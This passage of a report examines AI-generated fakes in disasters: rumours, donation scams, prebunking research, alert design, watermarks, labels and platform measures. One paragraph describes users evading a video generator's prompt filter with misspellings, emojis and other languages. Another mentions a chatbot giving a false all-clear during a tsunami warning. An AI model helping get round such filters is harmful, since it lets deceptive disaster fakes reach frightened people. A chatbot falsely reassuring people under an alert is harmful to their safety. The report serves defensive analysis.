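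There was no militia. The sheriff's office concluded that a 44-year-old man had acted alone. He had an AR-style rifle and two handguns, and officers charged him with "going armed to the terror of the public", a misdemeanour. In ABC News' *Man accused of making threat says he believed social media reports*, he says he believed posts about FEMA withholding supplies and called for volunteers to "overtake the FEMA site in Lake Lure". He found no supplies being withheld when he arrived, and says he stayed to volunteer all day. A sheriff's captain doubted this and asked why he was armed.

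The interruption was limited. FEMA moved its door-to-door teams to fixed sites in neighbourhoods, and housing inspectors stopped booking visits. Search and rescue continued and the recovery centres stayed open, according to FEMA (2024), which announced on Monday, October 14, that normal work would resume. By then it had given more than $96 million to over 75,000 households. There is no count of the households that missed a visit that weekend. The people who most needed one were probably those without power or a phone signal, who couldn't easily apply any other way.

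The pause then led to a new rumour that FEMA had pulled out of the hurricane-hit areas altogether. On its *Rumor* page, FEMA calls this false and describes the move to fixed sites, but doesn't mention the advice to leave Rutherford County. A resident who had heard about the email could reasonably have found the denial incomplete. Agencies do better to admit the true part of a rumour when they correct it.

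Roy Cooper, the state's governor, said that online misinformation was contributing to threats against responders. The arrested man's own account supports this, though he had an interest in presenting himself as misled, and he did not mention a picture in it. AI-generated images, such as the girl with the puppy, were circulating at the time, alongside criticism of the federal response. They may have added to the anger, but there is no evidence that they led to the threat. False rumours had also halted emergency work in New Orleans in 2005 and in Kerala in 2018, before these tools existed.

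### Donation fraud

Criminals have used AI-generated pictures to collect money since at least February 2023, when earthquakes killed tens of thousands of people in Turkey and Syria. Some of the pictures showed rescuers with six fingers. Popular Science's *Charity scammers’ latest weapon is AI-generated art* describes a Twitter account that posted an AI-generated picture of a firefighter with Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses for payments. Cryptocurrency suits this kind of fraud because victims can almost never get it back.

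Asia Business Daily's *AI-generated fake images used... Earthquake 'donation scams' rampant on SNS* summarises a BBC investigation into fake earthquake donation appeals, which used TikTok, Twitter and PayPal. Many of the accounts posted real footage of the damage or rescue workers, so AI was only one way to make an appeal look genuine.

The known sums are small. The BBC found that one PayPal appeal had raised $900, but the page's creator had donated $500 of it. It isn't clear whether that page used an AI picture. Digital Camera World's *Fake AI images hit new low, as scammers exploit Turkey-Syria earthquake* explains that the scammers donated to themselves to make the appeals look authentic, and that many of the pages had very few followers. The total on such a page is therefore a poor guide to what victims lost, and the money sent to the cryptocurrency addresses is even harder to count.

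Reports of later cases don't include sums of money. After an earthquake in Dingri, Tibet, in January 2025, accounts used old photographs and AI-generated pictures, including one of a boy buried in rubble, to ask for donations, and police detained some of the people responsible, according to OECD's *AI-generated images fuel earthquake misinformation* (2025). OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used in Scam Targeting Families of Deceased Firefighters in France* (2026) describes a fake fundraiser for the families of firefighters who died in Mérignac. It reports financial harm before the scam was detected and blocked.

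AI probably helps scammers more by getting past the reverse image search that would expose a stolen photograph than by making their pictures more emotionally powerful. This helps them only if donors run such searches, and most probably don't. Checking whether the charity exists works equally well whether the picture is stolen or AI-generated.

The larger harm might be that people who have read about fake appeals give less to real ones, but no study of donations seems to have tested this.

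### What the Red Cross found in 2026

The IFRC's *World Disasters Report 2026* is the fullest account of how falsehoods hinder aid, but almost none of it concerns AI. It covers "harmful information", which includes hate speech and true information used to do harm, as well as falsehoods.

Many of its examples are about aid workers who lost people's trust or could no longer reach them. After the Valencia floods in Spain, false claims that the Spanish Red Cross was diverting aid to migrants fuelled xenophobic attacks on volunteers, according to IFRC (2026). In South Sudan, people avoided food aid because of rumours that it was poisoned, and threats against local Red Cross staff temporarily disrupted the work. In Kenya, an influencer's tweet during the 2024 protests falsely claimed that Red Cross vehicles were carrying politicians. IFRC's *From context to consequence* (2026) reports that people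 then attacked the vehicles, which disrupted first aid. These effects are more serious than any on record for an AI fake, and they came from false claims that take only a sentence to make.

The IFRC says some donors have given too much weight to rumours about national Red Cross societies instead of asking the societies directly, and that communities have suffered as a result. It doesn't name the donors or say how much money was involved. Aid organisations have an interest in describing criticism as rumour, so the claim needs more evidence than the IFRC provides.

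During the 2024 wildfires in Jasper, Alberta, a coordinated campaign falsely claimed that the Canadian Red Cross was absent and that donations wouldn't reach the town. The organisation surveys the public every year and runs extra surveys after big disasters, so it can compare trust before and after. Trust in it rose in the area, although many people still believed the campaign's main claims.

Something similar happened after Hurricane Fiona in 2022. Many respondents thought the Canadian Red Cross had been slow or had mismanaged its response, but they also believed that help eventually got through, and trust rose across the region. The organisation admits that it struggled to expand its programmes quickly, so some of what it classes as misinformation was probably fair criticism.

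The New Zealand Red Cross faced false accusations of fraud after the storms of 2022 and 2023, including Cyclone Gabrielle. It reports that public opinion of it fell at first but is now better than before the storms, and that answering the accusations was hard and painful. This is the organisation's own assessment of its recovery, and its account doesn't include the survey figures.

The Slovak Red Cross sent a survey to 450 volunteers, and about a quarter replied. Of those, 55% said strangers had frequently or occasionally confronted them with accusations based on disinformation. Volunteers with a bad experience were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may well be lower. Only 40% of the incidents were about the Slovak Red Cross itself.

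The report's chapter on harm to aid mentions AI-made pictures only in a quotation from a community member in China, who describes people feeding old disaster photographs into a chatbot to produce fake images because "online views equal money". The report's section on AI says that accounts of harm from AI-generated fakes are anecdotal and that their scale is hard to assess. It also cites research suggesting that simple manipulations may do as much harm as sophisticated ones, since the hard part is getting people to see a fake.

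One of the Red Cross's own cases fits that view. A video that supposedly shows trunks of cash belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross has resurfaced in one crisis after another since 2011. The organisation has denied it every time.

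## What can emergency agencies do?

Emergency agencies have tried several ways to counter false content, but almost none have published measurements of whether their efforts worked. The best evidence comes from experiments on corrections and the wording of warnings, but the participants were not in danger.

### Before a disaster

Prebunking means warning people about a falsehood before they encounter it. Agencies can prepare these warnings in advance because the same rumours keep coming back. After a real earthquake people predict a bigger one, and fake sharks turn up in flood after flood. *A toolbox to deal with misinformation in disaster risk management* (Vicari, Komendatova and colleagues, 2025) describes social media tools for prebunking and debunking (correcting a falsehood afterwards) at the European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre, which publishes information about earthquakes.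 Agencies in many countries are instead "strangely silent", according to the AIDR commentary. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories published the prebunks of invented storms and tremors in September 2026.

The commentary claims that prebunking with simple warnings, such as social media posts, cuts belief in false climate claims and sharing of them by 33%, and that prebunking with games or workshops cuts both by 75%. It cites a 2022 article for these figures, but that article reviews other people's research. The 33% may come from a 2017 experiment in which a short warning preserved about a third of the effect of an accurate message about climate science. That is not the same as a 33% fall in belief, so agencies shouldn't expect results on this scale.

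Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested both methods across two experiments with 1,223 American adults. Most participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The second version of the article included invented experts and statistics. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had read something harmless.

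Some participants first read a prebunk explaining that AI tools pick up human biases and make up facts. In both experiments, it lowered their trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the misleading article's influence on their answers. In the second experiment, other participants read a 77-word debunk after the article, which did reduce its influence. The debunk told them that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the case against the theory. People who read both the prebunk and the debunk answered much like people who had never read the article.

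The experiments don't prove that debunking works better than prebunking. Debunking had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and prebunking had an effect of 0.25, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence that combining them completely removed the article's influence is also weak, because it rests only on the researchers not detecting a difference between groups of about 100 people.

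The result is still useful to agencies because the prebunk warned about AI as a source rather than about the particular falsehood. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes, had no effect either. A general notice that AI pictures are circulating is the same kind of warning, and it could make residents doubt real pictures too. An agency would probably do better to name the likely rumour in advance and give people a way to check it, for example by publishing a dam's water level where residents can find it before anyone claims the dam is failing. Nobody seems to have tested this in a real flood.

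Teaching people to spot fakes for themselves is harder. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real. A chatbot with web search discussed each item with them for up to nine rounds and tried to talk them out of wrong answers. With this help, their accuracy rose by an average of 21%. When they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, and the drop was largest for fake items.

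With so few participants, boredom could account for part of that decline, but there is no sign in the study that the conversations taught anyone a lasting skill. The conditions also favoured the chatbot, because the researchers removed the six of their original 55 items that it got wrong, and nobody can screen out such questions in the first hours of a disaster.

Agencies can publish official information in one well-known place, where people can check a claim without being good at spotting fakes. The British government's website lists current and past emergency alerts, so anyone who receives a screenshot of an alert can check whether it was sent. This helps only people who know the page exists and still have an internet connection, so agencies need to advertise it before a disaster and repeat the same information on the radio.

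Agreements with platforms can give an agency a verified account and a named person to call. In the United States, asking platforms to remove posts has become legally and politically risky. Two states sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove content. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because they lacked standing, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered federal staff not to take part in unconstitutional limits on speech. An agency can avoid most of this risk by asking platforms to show official warnings more prominently instead of deleting residents' posts.

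Agencies can make agreements with trusted local people to reach places that platforms can't. IFRC expects false information to move increasingly into closed, encrypted chats such as WhatsApp groups, where an agency can't see it but a pastor or shopkeeper may already be a member. Building these links takes time. Researchers in Austin, Texas, found that it took a lot of effort to recruit residents who don't speak English for a survey about emergencies, and city officials told them that some communities trust institutions less, according to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025).

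There seems to be no published evaluation of an emergency exercise that included AI-made fakes. Such an exercise would be easy to run. The organisers of a flood exercise could send the control room a fake picture of a broken bridge and time how long staff take to reach someone who can see the bridge. They should also send a real picture that looks fake, since staff who practise only on fakes may learn to ignore real reports too.

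### During the disaster

The most reliable measure is a complete warning, sent early, because it leaves people less to look up elsewhere. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested phone alerts written with the Warning Lexicon, a standard guide to what a warning should contain and how to write it. The guide includes the elements that older research recommended and also tells writers to say where people can find out more. Participants understood and believed these alerts more than alerts written in the usual way, and felt more able to act on them. This held even when the usual alert was complete, so the standard wording helped as well as the content. The sample was 973 people from New York City (Sutton, 2025). The study measured reactions to a test message, and no participant saw a competing fake message.

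*Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025) describes the Message Design Dashboard, an online tool that prompts officials for each part of an alert, so they don't need to memorise the method. In 2021 FEMA hired Sutton's team at the University at Albany to build it. The article also describes a bill that Representative Kevin Mullin of California was drafting to require FEMA to give local authorities more technical and financial help with alerts.

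Agencies often neglect to follow up on an alert, and the follow-ups they do send frequently state only that the alert has expired or been cancelled. In *Are we safe yet?*, researchers showed 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, an alert about an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire, with or without a follow-up. People who got a follow-up were less afraid and less angry, and found the agency more credible and open. Regular official updates also give people something to compare with a false all-clear, such as the one Grok generated during the Pacific tsunami warning.

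Emergency agencies can publish rumour-control pages. FEMA did so after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Hurricane Helene in 2024, and North Carolina's Department of Public Safety published its own list of facts and rumours after Helene. One false claim was that Helene survivors would get only $750 from FEMA. FEMA explained that this was a first payment for urgent needs such as food, and that people could qualify for more.

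Agencies should probably answer a rumour with evidence. Vicari and colleagues describe research that compared three responses to a South Korean rumour about radioactive food: refuting it with evidence, denying it flatly and attacking whoever started it. Refuting it with evidence worked best. They also cite a study of Hurricanes Harvey and Irma as showing that verified government accounts debunk rumours effectively. That study counted tweets about the rumour of immigration checks at shelters, so it shows whose corrections spread but not whether they changed what anyone did.

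Neither FEMA nor North Carolina seems to have published evidence that its page changed what people believed. FEMA's page was already up when an armed man went to Lake Lure because of posts about withheld supplies. This is only one case, but it suggests a weakness of such pages. They reach people who are willing to look up a claim on a government website, and many people who believe these rumours distrust the government.

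Some communicators object that a rumour page spreads the rumours it lists. Psychologists have good evidence for the mechanism, called the illusory truth effect. Repetition makes a claim easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for accuracy. Rani and colleagues note that even people who know the subject well are vulnerable. They also cite recent work in which corrections sometimes backfired, particularly when people were distracted or overloaded, as most people are in an evacuation.

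But Spearing and colleagues' debunk worked on people who had read the falsehood a few minutes earlier. For people who have already seen a rumour, the benefit of a correction outweighs the harm of repeating it. The risk is that a correction introduces the rumour to people who haven't heard it. Most of the Harvey tweets about the shelter rumour were corrections, so some people must have first learned of it that way, though nobody has counted how many.

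Agencies can reduce the risk of spreading a rumour by answering it by name only in the Facebook group where it is circulating. In phone alerts and radio bulletins, they can give just the true information, such as "all shelters are open to everyone". When they have to show a fake picture, they should stamp the word "fake" across it, because people will screenshot it without the caption.

Agencies can warn residents directly about AI-generated content. In August 2025 the British Columbia Wildfire Service warned residents about viral AI-generated fire pictures, which York University calls one of the first communications of its kind. After the floods of November 2026, officials in Fannin County, Georgia, blamed AI-generated misinformation in general terms. Neither notice's effect has been measured. The Canadian notice was probably more useful, because residents could connect it with pictures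 they had seen. A general complaint about AI is closer to the prebunk that lowered trust without reducing the falsehood's influence.

Staff can check a picture against a camera, a river gauge or a person nearby before acting on it. If a mistake could kill people, they can stop traffic first and then check. A council webcam was enough to disprove the Queensland bridge hoax, but engineers had to go to the bridge in Lancaster. Agencies can prepare by listing which cameras, sensors and phone numbers cover each bridge, dam and hospital. Software that estimates whether a picture is AI-made is too unreliable to replace these checks.

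### After the disaster

Corrections remain necessary after a flood has receded, because people often keep relying on a falsehood even after accepting that it was wrong. Research reviewed by Rani and colleagues suggests that people need another explanation to replace it. In one earlier study they cite, conversations with a chatbot cut belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without giving counterevidence. An agency can't talk with every resident, but after a false report about a bridge, for example, it can explain what really happened and publish the inspection photographs.

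Few agencies seem to keep a public log of the false content they dealt with. A useful entry would record when staff first saw an item, where it was circulating, how they established that it was false, how they responded and how many hours they spent on it. RAND's *The Role of AI in Meeting a Great Emergency Management Challenge* (2024) describes police and government agencies spending precious time after Hurricane Helene on conspiracy theories, including a claim that someone had bulldozed land to hide dead bodies, and reports that this hurt responders' morale. It calls the misinformation "AI-powered", although most of the false claims after Helene were ordinary text. With a log, an agency could say how much of that time went on AI fakes.

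A review should also check the legal advice an agency gives the public. York University's article recommends publicising section 181 of Canada's Criminal Code, which it describes as a ban on deliberately spreading false information. The Supreme Court of Canada struck that section down in 1992 and Parliament later repealed it, so an agency that followed the advice would be threatening people with a law that no longer exists.

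### Agencies' own use of AI

Monitoring is the least controversial use of AI. Engineers at Texas A&M University have built a system that filters disaster, weather and humanitarian reports and sorts them into categories to help emergency staff find what they need, according to Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026). Inside Climate News describes a study in which researchers argue that AI can gather, verify and map information in real time. Gathering and mapping are realistic, but verifying information from the posts alone is not, because software is poor at telling AI-made posts from human ones. If a monitoring tool shows that 400 people are asking about a dam, someone still has to phone the dam to check its condition.

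Emergency agencies are at an early stage of adopting AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or only evaluating it. The 740 staff who answered thought AI should start with routine work such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes workshops in which most of the American emergency managers were cautious, and mentioned bias and systems whose reasoning they couldn't inspect. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) set out to match the products on sale to 45 kinds of emergency work, and Bittle reports that hundreds of companies are marketing such tools.

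Many of those companies want to help officials write to the public, which could be useful because officials often write badly. Snair, Miller and Erwin's *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* includes a mock alert from a fictional county that orders everyone in the "ERZ" to begin "SIP protocols" after a "LVL 3 HAZMAT incident". The alert means that ammonia is leaking from a derailed train and people should stay indoors. A chatbot can turn that into plain English in seconds. Florida has gone further. Its emergency management division, the University of Florida and the company Futuri have launched what they call the first AI-driven emergency broadcast system, according to TV Technology's *Florida Launches AI-Powered Emergency Communications System*.

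The evidence on whether people trust AI-written messages points in different directions, partly because the studies asked different questions:

- In Austin, researchers ran preparedness advertisements on Facebook in February 2025, some written by people and some by AI. The AI-written ones made viewers more concerned, and viewers often found them more credible. The human-written ones made people feel safer, which the researchers thought might leave them less inclined to prepare. The university's article gives no figures, and the advertisements weren't warnings of an immediate danger.
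- In *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, two online experiments with 599 people in China, participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. They trusted them most when both agreed.
- Cheng, in *Building trust in AI during crises*, surveyed people in the United States and Britain and found that trust rose when an organisation disclosed its use of AI, especially if it mentioned human oversight. This account gives no figures either.
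- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a nationally representative sample of British adults, who rated text as less accurate when it had an AI label.

Taken together, these results suggest that people accept AI as a drafting tool but distrust it as the authority behind a warning. An alert signed by a county and checked by a named duty officer would therefore probably keep most of its credibility even if the county disclosed that AI had drafted it. This is a guess, because none of these studies randomly added an AI label to an official evacuation order.

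In the Chinese experiments, people who saw two conflicting warnings tended to follow the more severe one because they expected to regret ignoring it. If a chatbot wrongly tells people they are safe, they should therefore still tend to follow the official warning, provided they have seen it. But they would also tend to follow a fake warning about an invented storm over a milder official message.

Trust is a poor guide to whether a message is right. Local people trusted the county manager who published an inaccurate wind graphic after Hurricane Isaias, and their trust made the mistake more dangerous. Agencies also need someone who speaks the language to read a translated evacuation order before they send it. The Austin team, which is building a chatbot to give emergency guidance in several languages, found that the software struggled with regional variations and with words that have no English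 equivalent.

### Fewer staff and less trust

Most of the measures for use during a disaster need staff. Watching social media around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, not counting holiday cover. FEMA had about 23,350 staff in June 2025, 9.5% fewer than in January, according to the Government Accountability Office, and IFRC describes deep cuts in humanitarian funding that year. An agency with few staff should favour work it can finish before a disaster, such as alert templates, a page listing every alert and the list of cameras. Otherwise, the same two or three people will have to correct rumours and write evacuation notices at the same time.

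Distrust of the agencies themselves is harder to plan for. After the 2023 fires on Maui, rumours spread that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for emergency aid. Bittle writes that this raised traumatic memories of colonisation in a community with a significant Indigenous population. To believe a denial on FEMA's website, people have to trust the agency they fear.

The Red Cross and the Australian commentary agree that silence is harmful but disagree about how far agencies should confront falsehoods directly. The commentary recommends prebunking falsehoods, then debunking whatever gets through. It argues that this fits easily into normal communication work, and that followers who have learned to spot the tricks will then correct others. A workshop that the Red Cross federation held in July 2025 concluded that organisations shouldn't try to counter every falsehood, and should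 put their effort into amplifying sources that communities already trust. It also recommended measuring community trust routinely, producing a steady supply of good information and training staff and volunteers to understand AI.

Neither approach has been tested in a trial during a disaster. The Australian approach assumes that people will listen to the agency, which is reasonable where a town respects its fire service. The Red Cross approach is more promising in a place like Maui, because a neighbour who applied for aid and kept her house is better evidence that applying is safe than a web page is. It is also cheaper, but it depends on relationships that the agency must build years earlier.

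The workshop's most contestable conclusion was that organisations send messages late because they check too much first, and that they should accept more risk. But the mistaken wolf alert in Daejeon shows what can happen when an agency checks too little. An agency can avoid both mistakes by immediately publishing what it knows, what it is still checking and when it will give an update. For example, it could say, "We have seen a picture of the bridge, engineers are on their way, and we will update you at 1 a.m." This message would be accurate even if the picture turned out to be fake.

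## What can model providers and platforms do?

Emergency agencies usually learn of a fake after many people have seen it. The companies that run image generators, chatbots and social networks can act earlier, when somebody types a prompt, asks a question or uploads a file. Connecting chatbots to official alerts has the best evidence, and hidden watermarks have helped fact-checkers identify several fakes. The visible labels that platforms attach are weaker because they disappear when someone copies a clip to another site, and they change few people's minds even when they remain.

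### Refusing to make disaster scenes

Providers can screen prompts and refuse some of them. For disasters, the narrowest useful rule would be to refuse to generate realistic scenes of a named place while it is under an official alert. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published such a rule. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bans passing off generated content as human work to deceive, but whether someone violates that ban depends on how they use a picture after generating it.

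The fakes are better evidence of what providers' tools allow than the providers' policies are. During the emergencies, people used OpenAI's or Google's tools to make many of the Melissa clips, the Afghan earthquake pictures and, allegedly, the fake of the Daejeon wolf.

People could get around a refusal quite easily. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) examined 254 comments under 41 Sora videos and found users sharing ways to get past the prompt filter, such as misspellings, emojis and other languages. Someone could also ask for a scene of an unnamed Caribbean airport after a storm and write "Kingston" in the caption. A rule that applied only during active alerts would have missed the clip of the exploding dam, which was online long before the Nepal flood.

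The rule might still stop casual jokers, who have little reason to try a second time. It would also inconvenience other users only slightly, since it would apply to a small area for a few days. Nobody seems to have tested it.

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026, and scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, the company attributes the decision to its need to focus and the growing demand for computing power, and doesn't mention misuse. By then, generators from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google ranked well ahead of Sora, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, so people who wanted to make fake flood videos had plenty of alternatives. The closure may have hurt fact-checkers more, because Sora's logo had made the Melissa clips easy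 to identify. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the product may return.

### Watermarks and provenance metadata

A watermark is a mark that a generator puts into its output. Anyone can read a visible logo, but they can also crop or blur it. A hidden watermark such as SynthID is a pattern in the pixels that only software can detect, and it can survive copying, as it did with the Afghan pictures.

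Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026) that the record can name the AI tool, the author and the edits. The record is stored in the image file but not in the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and platforms that don't support the standard may remove it. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the standard.

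Metadata can also help show that a photograph is real. If an engineer's camera signed each picture as it was taken, a control room could confirm that a photograph of a cracked bridge came from that camera. This would be a good defence against the liar's dividend. Most residents' pictures will probably lack signatures for years, though, so a rescue coordinator shouldn't treat an unsigned picture as a fake.

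The lack of a watermark is only weak evidence that a video is real. In November 2026, Lead Stories ran a video of waves flooding Gordon's Bay, in South Africa, through Google's SynthID checker, which found no watermark. But the video showed cars on top of what looked like houses, and an earlier copy on TikTok had an AI label. The maker may have used a generator that doesn't add SynthID, or the watermark may not have survived copying.

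Text is harder to mark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its chatbot Claude under new European rules, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Text watermarks generally bias the choice between suitable words in a pattern that software can test for. The test needs a fairly long passage, so a fake plea for help would probably be too short.

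### How labels get lost

Platforms mostly rely on users to label AI content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers. The platforms usually label the output of their own AI tools automatically. The 18 people in the researchers' focus groups considered self-disclosure the least reliable method because anyone can lie. A few had struggled to label content themselves, including one who couldn't work out how to use Instagram's AI option.

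Accurate AI labels can also be lost when people repost a video on another platform. On November 25, 2026, a TikTok account posted a video of floodwater near the Transamerica Pyramid in downtown San Francisco, labeled "contains AI-generated media". Five days later, an X user posted it as real, with the caption "Downtown San Francisco this is just the beginning". Lead Stories found no news reports of a flood there.

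The Gordon's Bay video had the same TikTok label on November 20. Three days later, an account called BNS Media posted it on Meta's Threads in what looked like a news report, with the account's logo and text over the picture and a caption about possible damage to coastal properties. A clip of Hurricane Melissa's eye, which its maker had captioned on TikTok as an AI simulation, also spread as real on Facebook, X and Instagram, according to Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI*.

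TikTok's labels worked on TikTok in all these cases except the last, where the maker's caption disclosed that the video was AI-generated. But a label is part of the platform's page, so a copy of the video doesn't show it unless the next platform finds a mark in the file and adds its own label. Detection software can't make up for a missing label, since the fine-tuned models in RA-Bench missed nearly every fake after simulated sharing.

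Platforms could share digital fingerprints of clips that carry an AI label, as they already do for images of child abuse. X could then have recognised the San Francisco video when someone uploaded it. A fingerprint can still match after some compression and cropping, though an overlay like BNS Media's might prevent a match. Companies don't seem to share AI labels this way, even though it would need no new detection technology.

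### What labels do to viewers

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked whether they believed each post's claim. Twelve posts made true claims and twelve made false ones, and each set had six AI-generated pictures and six made by people. One group saw no labels, and a second saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. For the third group, a third of the pictures were labeled incorrectly, so some real photographs had a label and some AI pictures had none.

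The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none. The percentage-point changes are rough estimates calculated from the study's statistical model.

| Picture | Claim | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Up about 3 points |
| AI-generated | True | Down about 5 points |
| Made by people | False | Down about 3 points |
| Made by people | True | No detectable change |

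The labels helped a little with the problem they were meant to solve, but people also used them to judge whether the claim was true. This made them less likely to believe true claims with an AI illustration and more likely to believe false claims with a real photograph. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, and the difference was only just statistically significant. They relied on the labels even in the group where a third of the labels were wrong.

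The third row of the table matters most in disasters, because old footage with a new caption seems to be more common than AI fakes. Suppose a resident's feed contains 100 false posts with AI pictures and 200 with recycled real footage. If the study's estimates held, labels would prevent about three mistaken beliefs and cause about six. The mix of posts is invented, and the participants judged general news rather than a flood in their own town, so the example shows only that labels could do net harm.

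The second row would apply to an agency that puts an AI illustration on an accurate warning. This fits Bünzli and Eppler's findings on trust in the sender.

A label giving the date and place of the footage would avoid much of this, because it would address the claim being made. Platforms could label recycled clips this way as easily as AI-generated ones, though someone would have to check each clip first.

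### Official alerts in chatbots

A chatbot provider can have software look up official alerts for the user's area before the model answers. In Fadurudeen's replay study, supplying the alerts stopped the model from giving false reassurance. No label has shown as large a measured benefit, although the study covered one model and had one rater.

A chatbot's lookup of emergency alerts can fail at several points. The software has to work out where the user is, get the current alerts from the agency that issues them and discard test messages. The chatbot should then quote the alert, name the sender and link to the original. If the lookup fails, it should tell the user to turn on a radio. In the United States, providers can use the public feed from FEMA's alert gateway. Elsewhere, they would need a source for each country, and where there is none the chatbot should send people to their local agency.

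Google Search already shows a dedicated alert feature during some emergencies. This is safer than a generated summary because no model rewrites the warning. An official alert also has to take priority over anything else the chatbot finds, such as the live posts that Grok could read.

The big providers don't seem to have published figures on how often their chatbots find an active alert. They could measure this by replaying recorded alerts, as Fadurudeen did. Even a perfect lookup would miss a danger that officials haven't yet noticed, so a chatbot should never tell people they are safe because it found no alert.

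### Corrections, removal and ranking

The largest count of corrections on disaster posts is *Extreme Weather* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter rules for platforms. The group collected 300 of the most-liked false or misleading posts about extreme weather from the previous two years, 100 each from X, YouTube and Meta (Facebook and Instagram combined). Two researchers had to agree that each post was false or misleading and link to an independent fact-check.

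98% of the Meta posts, 99% of the X posts and all of the YouTube videos had no fact-check or user-written note. YouTube put general information panels on 59% of those videos, but these usually linked to something like a United Nations page explaining climate change, which doesn't help a viewer decide whether FEMA is confiscating food.

The researchers found these posts by searching the accounts of prominent climate change deniers for words such as "hurricane" and "FEMA", not by looking for AI-made content, so the sample is mostly political claims. It probably also overstates how often platforms fail to act. A post that gets a correction early may collect fewer likes and so be less likely to appear in the sample, and one that the platform deletes can't appear at all.

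X's notes appear only when enough contributors who usually disagree rate them helpful. Agreement is hard to reach on a claim about the federal government but should be easier on a video of sharks in a hotel pool. Notes did appear on that video and on the picture of the girl with the puppy. They may therefore work better on AI fakes than the 99% figure suggests, but they appear after people have started sharing the fakes. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025 and began testing notes that March.

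Platforms can also remove fakes, as TikTok did with Hurricane Melissa videos that journalists had pointed out, but this doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Removal makes the most sense for fake alerts and fake donation appeals, where a label might not stop someone from acting on them.

Platforms can show official warnings above all other posts, which avoids the need to judge each post. The same study of extreme-weather posts found that posts about the Los Angeles fires by Alex Jones, a conspiracy theorist, got 408 million views on X, more than the relevant posts of ten leading news outlets and ten emergency organisations combined. View counts include people who scrolled past and people far from the fires. Still, a resident searching for the fire should see the evacuation map first, regardless of which accounts are most popular that day. No platform seems to have published a test of whether moving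 official posts up changes what people do.

### Stopping the payments

Money is the best-documented motive for AI disaster fakes, so cutting off payment could reduce how many people make them. In March 2026, X announced that it would suspend accounts from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated, and permanently if they did it again. The announcement did not cover videos of natural disasters.

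The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that YouTube showed advertisements beside 29% of the misleading videos in its sample. X let five of the people behind the misleading posts sell subscriptions, and Meta shared advertising revenue with three. These accounts weren't necessarily using AI, but a page posting AI-generated storm content would use the same payment systems.

A platform has to know that a video is an undisclosed fake before it can withhold payment, and it may not find out for weeks. It could hold the earnings from posts about a current disaster for a month, then pay if nobody has shown the posts to be false. Honest local reporters would wait longer for their money, so the platform could exempt established ones. The delay wouldn't affect people who profit in other ways, such as by selling popular accounts or collecting cryptocurrency.

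### Satire, drills and open models

Some people object that these measures would stifle satire. Refusals could, because a generator that won't draw a politician in floodwater also blocks cartoonists, but labels interfere much less. When satire is evident to the audience, the EU requires only a light disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Works that are both creative and informative need the full label, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2026). A joke like the collapsed Queensland bridge would not qualify for the lighter disclosure, because many people could take it for news.

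Emergency planners also need realistic fakes for training. A provider could let verified agencies generate scenes that it refuses to make for others. A hidden watermark wouldn't spoil a drill and would help if a training clip leaked. The EU guidelines allow an exemption from marking for content that people see in real time and nobody records, as in virtual reality, if marking isn't technically feasible and the participants know that AI made the content. A virtual flood exercise could qualify.

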